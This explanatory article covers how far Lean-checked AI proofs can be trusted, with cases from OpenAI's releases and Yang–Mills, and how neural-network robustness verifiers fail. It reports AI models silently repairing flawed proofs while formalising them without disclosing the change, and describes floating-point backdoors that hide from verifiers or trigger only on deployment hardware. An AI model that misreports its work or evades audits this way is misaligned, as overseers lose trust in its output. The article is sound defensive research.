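Lean4lean may become another verified kernel. In October its proof of consistency was unfinished, and de Moura expected it to be done within a few months. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the underlying theory, though nobody had published it. He had seen con-leche used in November, when mathematicians rushed to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

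Each of these repairs also gives people more to understand. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, and AI translated the program into Rust. The Chinese news site Huxiu covered Hales's article in *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?", 2026), which described a "summer of soundness bugs". According to Huxiu, Hales and Tao worry less about any particular bug than about whether people can still tell if the whole chain of checking deserves their trust. Con-leche at least gives people a short theorem to examine and a written explanation of its proof.

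### Rechecking tens of millions of lines

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. It executes about 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, so the proof of consistency did not make it slower.

AI-written projects can be far larger. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. Members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. At its speed on Mathlib, con-leche would check 50 million lines in a little over half an hour, if the time grew in proportion to the number of lines. But de Moura says the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

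Getting the proof to the other kernels is part of the difficulty. Lean has to export the whole development in a format they can read, and de Moura wants a more compact binary format. He also wants the external kernels to check incrementally, rechecking only what a change affects. Without this, someone who repairs one lemma in a library of 50 million lines has to rerun the whole external check.

Some people lack the hardware for even the ordinary first check, compiling the proof. Kevin Buzzard recounts on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

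## AI-written mathematics and the checking of its statements

After a sound kernel accepts a Lean proof, someone still has to check whether the proved theorem is the one its authors announced. Mathematicians had hundreds of such theorems to check after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. An internal AI model wrote the papers, which list only "OpenAI" as author. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the papers cover 372 of them.

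*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model spent an average of three hours on each result, while a referee often needs weeks to read one paper.

### How many of the papers had a Lean proof?

Many of the papers came with Lean code, but the published counts differ. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard says that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers did, which would be about 325. He also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40 per cent of 722. Leech and colleagues report a complete Lean proof for 42 per cent of results. That would be 156 results if the percentage is a share of the 372 problems, as their other percentages are, or 303 if it is a share of the papers. The counts may differ because one problem can have several papers and some of the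 code is incomplete. On any of these counts, more than half of the papers had no Lean code, which roughly fits the estimate in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half were unverified at release.

Some of the Lean code also proves less than its paper does. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were unfinished and included whatever it had.

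His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code attached to a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same defect.

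The code for paper 194 is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, which checks a proof against a statement in a separate trusted file. But OpenAI supplied both the challenge file and the proof, so a pass shows only that OpenAI proved the corollary. Comparator protects readers against a substituted statement only if someone other than the proof's author wrote the challenge file, or at least read it.

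A later OpenAI release has a milder gap of this kind. In December the company posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the papers also assert that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the disproof has a Lean proof, but the claim of infinitely many spaces rests on the papers.

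Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. Buzzard reports that the three retracted papers had no Lean code and that a sign error caused all three retractions. A kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but the retractions are poor evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. About 60 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, so a single sign error would probably have occurred among them by chance.

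Errors in a release like this can also spread, because some of the papers rely on others. One 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, so checking it fully means checking those results as well as the 62 pages.

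### Questions to ask about a Lean proof

Buzzard wrote his article for people who hear that a theorem must be correct because it "was checked in Lean". He thinks the Lean code is important evidence, but he also thinks somebody has to test AI-generated code before relying on it. He first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, which an expert in Lean can usually, but not always, answer easily.

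Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. A reader can't assume that a repository of millions of lines will compile, and trying it carries a small risk. When he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox first, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

Code can compile and still depend on an unwanted axiom or exploit a bug, so an auditor also needs the axiom report and a run through independent checkers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes these checks for a separate set of ten results from OpenAI. The ten main files contained no `sorry`, declared no axioms and did not rely on compiled code for any calculation. Their metadata listed only Lean's three standard axioms. A crude search for `sorry` would have produced false positives, because the comparator challenge files state each theorem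 and use `sorry` in place of the proof.

A machine can do all of that, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture in the paper's title. A mistake in that comparison produces what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target".

When Leech and colleagues wrote their article, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard reported that people still hadn't tested many of the papers systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

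One way to reduce the work is to agree on the statement before anyone looks for a proof. The developers of Lean run a public benchmark that works this way. People carefully review each problem before it enters the benchmark, and comparator then checks the submitted solutions automatically. Each statement therefore needs only one review, however many AI systems attempt it. To keep the reviewing manageable, the benchmark mainly accepts problems that need no more than about a page of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, though many open problems need far more.

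### How long is a statement?

The length of a proof says almost nothing about the length of its statement:

| Theorem or conjecture | Lean proof | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | In OpenAI's October release | Nine lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines, from Anthropic | One or two lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | From the company Axiom | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
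| Hodge conjecture | None; Buzzard describes only a proposed statement | More than 10,000 lines of definitions |

The short statements are short because they use definitions that are already in Mathlib and that human experts have checked. The result about the *zeta function*, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, has a 199-page written proof. Its formal statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see "little room for rigging". Someone else has also rechecked the proof.

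Even a short statement can depend on a convention that a newcomer would miss. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's version also excludes the number 1, which may puzzle such a reader. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there.

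Axiom's theorem requires much more work from the reader. A *finite simple group* is a building block of finite symmetry, roughly as a prime is a building block of whole numbers. By the classification, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called *sporadic groups*. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement takes them from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, of which about 5,600 affect the statement's meaning. Buzzard has not met anybody who claims to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

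He thinks the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already accept. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and the kernel would accept no proof of it.

This argument catches only mistakes that make the statement false. If one of the families were defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the statement would be true but nearly worthless. A definition of "simple" that was too strict would also make the statement easier to prove, because fewer groups would have to appear on the list. A person with limited time should therefore look first for a list that is too broad and a definition of "simple" that is too strict.

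The same argument is much weaker for an open problem like the Hodge conjecture. Nobody knows whether the correct statement is true, so a successful proof would be weaker evidence that the 10,000 lines behind it are correct. An unexpectedly easy proof would even be a reason to suspect them.

### An easy "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a formal version that looks right:

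`∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0`

In words, for every even number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that subtracting both from n leaves 0. With ordinary subtraction, this is Goldbach's conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and subtracting one natural number from another must return a natural number, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. The last condition therefore holds whenever p + q is at least n.

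For n = 8, the intended answer is 3 and 5, but 11 and 2 also satisfy the formal version, where 8 − 11 is 0 and 0 − 2 is 0. The same method works for every n. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so we can always choose p larger than n and let q be 2.

Unlike the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, this Goldbach statement is true, so a proof would pass every automatic check. Asking for an example that satisfies the hypotheses wouldn't help either, since 4 is an even number greater than 2.

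A reader could still notice that the proof never uses the assumption that n is even. Without that assumption the real claim is false, because 11 would have to be 2 plus 9, and 9 isn't prime. But the formal version remains true for 11. The CPython reviewers apply a similar test when they ask whether a broken version of a function could also pass.

Searching for minus signs is of limited use, because a statement can contain subtraction and still be correct. This statement would be correct if its last condition were `n - p = q`. Since q is prime, it is at least 2, so the subtraction can't have been cut off at 0. The safest version uses `p + q = n`, which avoids subtraction.

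### Erdős problem 124

The outcome of a 2025 case depended on whether 1 counts as a power. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have written formal statements for many of them. Problem 124 starts with some whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

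Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version in Lean. That version allowed the power d⁰ = 1, which makes the problem easy. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … The first five add up to 10, and sums of them give every whole number up to 10. Including 7 extends the range to 17 without a gap. No gap appears as long as each power is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones.

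A short calculation shows that this always holds. Let N be the next power on the list. For each base d, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the powers below N for all the bases together add up to at least N − 1. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of the required kind, not just every sufficiently large one.

The harder question, which Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996, leaves out the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, 4, 7 and 9, and 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 cannot be made from it. The easy argument therefore cannot start, and the question has to be restricted to "sufficiently large" numbers.

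Aristotle's proof was valid, and its formal statement matched a published question, because Erdős had left out the extra condition when he described the problem elsewhere. Comparing the Lean code with that description alone would not have revealed the omission. A specialist who knew why the problem was supposed to be hard had a better chance of noticing it, because the proof was so short.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

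Mathematicians can agree that the formal statement is right and still disagree about what a Lean proof establishes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous open problem asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by them can stop being smooth after a finite time (*blow up*). On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of blow-up for a fluid pushed by a smooth external force. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to produce the 166-page paper, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines.

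Accounts differ on which problem OpenAI solved. *From Solvers to Research* describes the paper as claiming a resolution of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that OpenAI did not solve the version without a force, and that the version with a force is expected to be much easier and is less interesting. Both descriptions are defensible, because the official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof of blow-up, but many people use the problem's name for the version without one. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the version without a force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. The proof also has a numerical part, which he had not released when *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared, so other people could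 not yet rerun the whole argument.

Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection to OpenAI's September proof. They compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two contain different arguments. In their view, the Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

An AI model can correct a bad proof while translating it into Lean, so code that compiles does not show that the original proof was right. In one example, a model was given a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the expression equals 1. The model's Lean version compiled because it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

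This happens because the AI in such systems usually revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof has an error, the AI has to repair it or work around it to succeed, but nothing in the procedure requires the AI to report the change.

One of the two main examples from the Navier–Stokes paper concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F and produces another function by undoing a kind of differentiation. To control m derivatives of the new function, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma in the paper.

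The reason for the paper's number can be worked out roughly by treating F as a sum of waves with different frequencies:

- If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave of frequency k has a size of at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴.
- Undoing the differentiation can multiply this by about k.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by about kᵐ.

Each wave of frequency near k contributes about 1/k³. The surface is two-dimensional, so it has about k such waves, and together they contribute about 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, as the lemma requires. With one derivative fewer, they would together contribute about 1/k, and the sum over all k would be infinite.

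The paper's argument for four derivatives appears to be sound. The Lean version is also correct, but it used one more derivative than necessary. The extra one doesn't affect the proof of the main theorem, because F has derivatives of every order.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term in the paper's proof that two solutions of the equations must be equal. The written proof and the Lean proof split the term up differently, use different inequalities and reach different bounds. The written proof also relies on a theorem cited from elsewhere, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead. Lean therefore never checked whether the paper had applied the cited theorem correctly.

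This bound shows why a true result doesn't make its proof valid. If the two solutions are equal, both sides of the paper's inequality are 0, so the inequality holds. But the paper uses the inequality to prove that the solutions are equal, so using their equality to justify the inequality would be circular.

Bastounis and colleagues say in a disclaimer that they don't claim to have found an error in OpenAI's written proof, and they accept that the Lean code shows that "the theorem is correct". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. A charge that it doesn't would be far more serious, but the two examples from Bastounis and colleagues don't support it, because both concern steps inside the proof.

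OpenAI described its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. This could reasonably mean the main theorems, which the Lean code does prove, or it could include every lemma, in which case Lemma 8.6 would be a counterexample. A list of the numbered results in the paper that have an exact counterpart in Lean would remove the ambiguity.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, can be harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, so no automatic translator can be perfect. People can still compare a particular paper with a particular Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did. An AI model helped them, taking a little over three minutes to describe each of the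 two mismatches, but confirming its answers by hand was slow and delicate.

The mismatches are harmless if a reader only needs to know whether blow-up can happen, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 in another paper. That person can rely on the Lean version with its extra derivative, or check the stronger written version independently. Flyspeck had the same limitation, since it proved the Kepler conjecture without certifying the original text.

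Some authors now publish the Lean proof before a full explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that people were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, was released as about 17 million lines of Lean with only a short explanatory note. There was no full written argument that could differ from the Lean code or that mathematicians could learn from.

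Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to treating such theorems as settled. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean does part of the sceptic's job by rejecting every step that doesn't follow.

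Friedman's standard is a good one for understanding mathematics, but it is too demanding as a test of whether to accept a result. Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. The more practical worry is that Lean checks only the steps of a proof. A sceptical colleague at a seminar may also ask whether the theorem is really about the thing in its title, as five experts did for OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory.

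### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. In 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof, and the company took it to a group of physicists and mathematicians before releasing it. David Gross chaired the group, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara physics institute where Gross works, describes the existence proof as one part of a wider result about the theory of quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model.

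The members were unusually well qualified to read this statement. Gross had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering how the strong force behaves at short distances. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking that the Lean proof agreed with the informal one, as Bastounis and colleagues did for Navier–Stokes.

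Later that month, Douglas and colleagues reported that Lean had settled whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed.

A theorem that a theory exists can be too weak, as an extreme example shows. Mathematicians have general axioms for quantum field theories, which require, for example, that the laws of physics be the same everywhere. A theory of particles that never affect one another satisfies these axioms, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. It would therefore be easy to prove that some theory satisfies the axioms, but that theorem would have nothing to do with the strong force. The official prize description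 avoids this by also requiring that the theory match the known predictions for Yang–Mills theory at short distances. OpenAI's theorem fell short by much less than this example, which probably made its weakness harder to spot.

The proof was correct, so no kernel could have found this fault. The committee found it by asking what else could satisfy the theorem. Its stronger tests exposed the gap, and OpenAI's construction passed them, which showed that the construction was good enough even though the original theorem was too weak to show this.

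The twelve referees of the Kepler proof gave up after years of work. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version of OpenAI's proof is longer, at 1,147 pages. Yet the committee of five reached a verdict within weeks, largely because Lean did the checking that had exhausted the Kepler referees.

The committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work its construction builds on. A proof assistant such as Lean can't detect that either, because it records which lemmas a proof uses but not who first had the ideas.

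Other mathematicians criticised the committee for keeping the proof secret while it worked. It had promised to publish the Lean version first and the written pages later. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced the release on 9 November, with part of the material still missing.

Gross and his colleagues defended the delay by arguing that readers should receive a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The weakness of the theorem supports their argument. If OpenAI had published it immediately, many people would have read that Lean had confirmed the existence of Yang–Mills theory, and few of them could have seen the gap. But secrecy also excluded others who might have found the gap. Publishing the proof with a clear label that nobody had yet checked its statement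 would have avoided both problems.

The committee eventually did something close to this. It concluded that a group that reviews results should not also decide how long to withhold them, and it called for an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society. On 25 November it released all the OpenAI material it still held. It marked each item as unassessed and attached a list of the problems it knew about.

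## Robustness certificates for neural networks

OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem was correct but at first too weak to support the claim attached to it. The safety certificates that researchers already produce for neural networks also prove something narrower than people might expect. The usual certificate covers only small changes to a single input.

An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel, passes the numbers through several layers of arithmetic, and gives each possible class a score. It chooses the class with the highest score. A change too small for a person to notice can make it choose a different class. A *robustness certificate* rules this out around a given input x:

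`for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network chooses the same class for x′ as for x`

The bars stand for distance, and the inputs within distance ε of x make up the *ε-ball*. Some researchers measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel, and others use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1 on the first measure, every pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 0.1 at the same time.

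Testing cannot prove that a network is robust. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so trying every combination of just the lightest and darkest permitted values for each pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ tests. A program called a *verifier* instead tries to prove robustness by calculating bounds on what each layer of the network can output.

### A tiny network by hand

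Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

`h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)`

`h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)`

The function max(0, …), known as *ReLU*, replaces negative numbers with 0. The network outputs class A if h₁ is larger than h₂, and class B otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the network outputs A.

Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is at least 1.3 and the difference is at most 0.7, so h₁ exceeds h₂ by at least 0.6. This proves robustness for ε = 0.1. The method is called *interval bound propagation*. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in Lean, describes it as the simplest sound way to enclose a network's outputs.

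With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives h₁ ≥ 0.9 and h₂ ≤ 1.1, so the proof fails even though the network is still robust. h₁ reaches its bound only when x₁ = 0.7 and h₂ only when x₁ = 1.3, so no single input reaches both. Flyspeck's interval arithmetic had the same weakness.

A better verifier can split the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0.9.
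- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₁ − h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.

The network outputs class A in both cases. Splitting into cases like this is called *branch and bound*. The CROWN method also keeps its bounds as formulas, so that terms such as x₁ can cancel. With ε = 0.6, no proof exists, because the input (1, −0.1) gives h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.1, and the network outputs class B.

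A *complete* verifier is designed to keep splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Incomplete* verifiers save time by sometimes returning "unknown".

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proof above uses exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In exact arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 1. In standard double precision, the representable numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ and gets 0. If it subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1.

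Because of rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, and software libraries choose different orders for speed. The file formats for exchanging networks don't record enough detail to determine the order, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic proves something about a model of the network that leaves out rounding.

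Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a certificate false. They took images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until the certificate only just held. They then searched for a nearby image where rounding changed the network's classification. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five common ways of running the network, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

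Jia and Rinard also tried the incomplete verifier CROWN, whose looser bounds gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. But they could make CROWN issue a false certificate too by designing the network themselves.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding error to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network from the verifier MIPVerify. If someone brightened the top left pixel slightly, the network added 1 to its answer, so it classified a 3 as a 4. The switch was a neuron that calculated 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 when the trigger was present. The running network added the 1 last and got 1, which turned the backdoor on. MIPVerify's solver lost the 1 to rounding, so the backdoor never turned on in its calculations.

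The backdoor's trigger was well inside the ε-ball, so a correct verifier would have found every test image unsafe. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38 per cent were unsafe, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. Someone reading the weights might notice a number like 10¹⁷, but Zombori and colleagues could spread similarly large factors over 20 or 50 layers of modest weights.

Zombori and colleagues defended against this by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel, and the 1 becomes negligible. About half the time, this disables the backdoor permanently. In a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 per cent of the images. The change didn't affect the network's accuracy, but they expected other numerical attacks to get around the defence.

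*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later kind of backdoor that is triggered by the computing environment, such as the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions, rather than the input. Such a network could behave well on an auditor's machine and badly on a customer's. Making the verifier's arithmetic more careful wouldn't help, because the attack exploits the difference between the network as mathematically defined and the network as deployed.

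### False certificates from a verified program

Murray also tested a certifier that seemed much harder to fool. It has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 5 and L is 10, a change of 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 3, so the class stays the same. The test, for every competing class, is:

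`lead at x > L × ε`

L is usually an overestimate, and for three ordinary image networks the slack absorbed the rounding errors in practice. Murray found false certificates only for radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small side effect of the ReLUs, and L stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys some detail in the network's much smaller signals. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the network put in a different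 class. The same alteration to a network for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some false certificates.

The theorem about the certifier is still true, because it assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Its developers had pointed out this assumption. Murray's repair is to require a larger lead:

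`lead at x > L × ε + allowance for rounding`

The allowance for rounding has to cover every input in the ε-ball, not just x. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. On the unaltered MNIST network, the share of images it certified fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent. Measuring the rounding in the CIFAR-10 network itself raised that share to 32.95 per cent.

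AI tools helped write the Rocq proofs behind the repair, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. A separate Python program issues the certificates. It has not been proved correct, so users have to trust that it follows the theory. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way. According to Murray, most other verifiers, including the leading tool α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

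### The yearly competition

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, and the field's main public check on them is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing for "unknown".

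The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier years they allowed a small numerical tolerance, so in principle they could have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. Since 2026 the counterexample's input has to meet the conditions exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

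The table shows some of the 2026 results. The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

| Tool | Place | Credited as proved | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
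| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate's developer blames its high total on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. This fault is fairly harmless, because anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous, because the organisers can detect one only if somebody finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

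SobolBox shows how weak this check is. It tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if nothing it found comes close to violating it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It still got credit for 204 of them, with only two wrong results of any kind. Under the scoring system, a tool that guesses gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

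This also limits what one can conclude about Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months. Placing second with no recorded errors is impressive for an AI-written verifier, but it doesn't show that all 1,947 proofs are valid.

Problems with known answers are a better test. One set in the competition consists of 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, converted into networks. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust answers almost everywhere else, which left 206 counterexamples that standard searches couldn't find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug.

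In one of its two modes, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported proofs for 10 of the 206, and so did NeuralSAT. Both tools relied on the same library, which handled networks that average small patches of an image as if the patches never overlapped. Comparing the tools' results would not have exposed this shared fault, just as lean4lean could not expose the kernel bug it had copied from Lean. The library's developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

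A third tool, the 2023 version of Marabou, "proved" 29. In that year's competition it had reported proofs for every problem in a set of image networks, and no other entrant could find a counterexample to any. The results later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an outside solver.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Users don't have to trust a verifier as much if it writes out its proof for a simpler program to check. CompCert similarly checks the output of its unproved code. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of Marabou that writes out such proofs. Marabou's proof is a tree of cases, and each branch ends with a short calculation that rules out a counterexample in that case.

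For the tiny network with ε = 0.3, the tree would have two branches. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, a counterexample requires 2x₂ ≤ 0, but x₂ is at least 0.2. Otherwise, it requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but that sum is at least 0.9. The checker verifies the arithmetic and confirms that the branches cover every case. If rounding led Marabou to a false conclusion, the check should fail and warn the user.

The first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so people had reason to doubt it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it. *TorchLean* instead uses Lean to recalculate the interval bounds from an outside verifier one step at a time.

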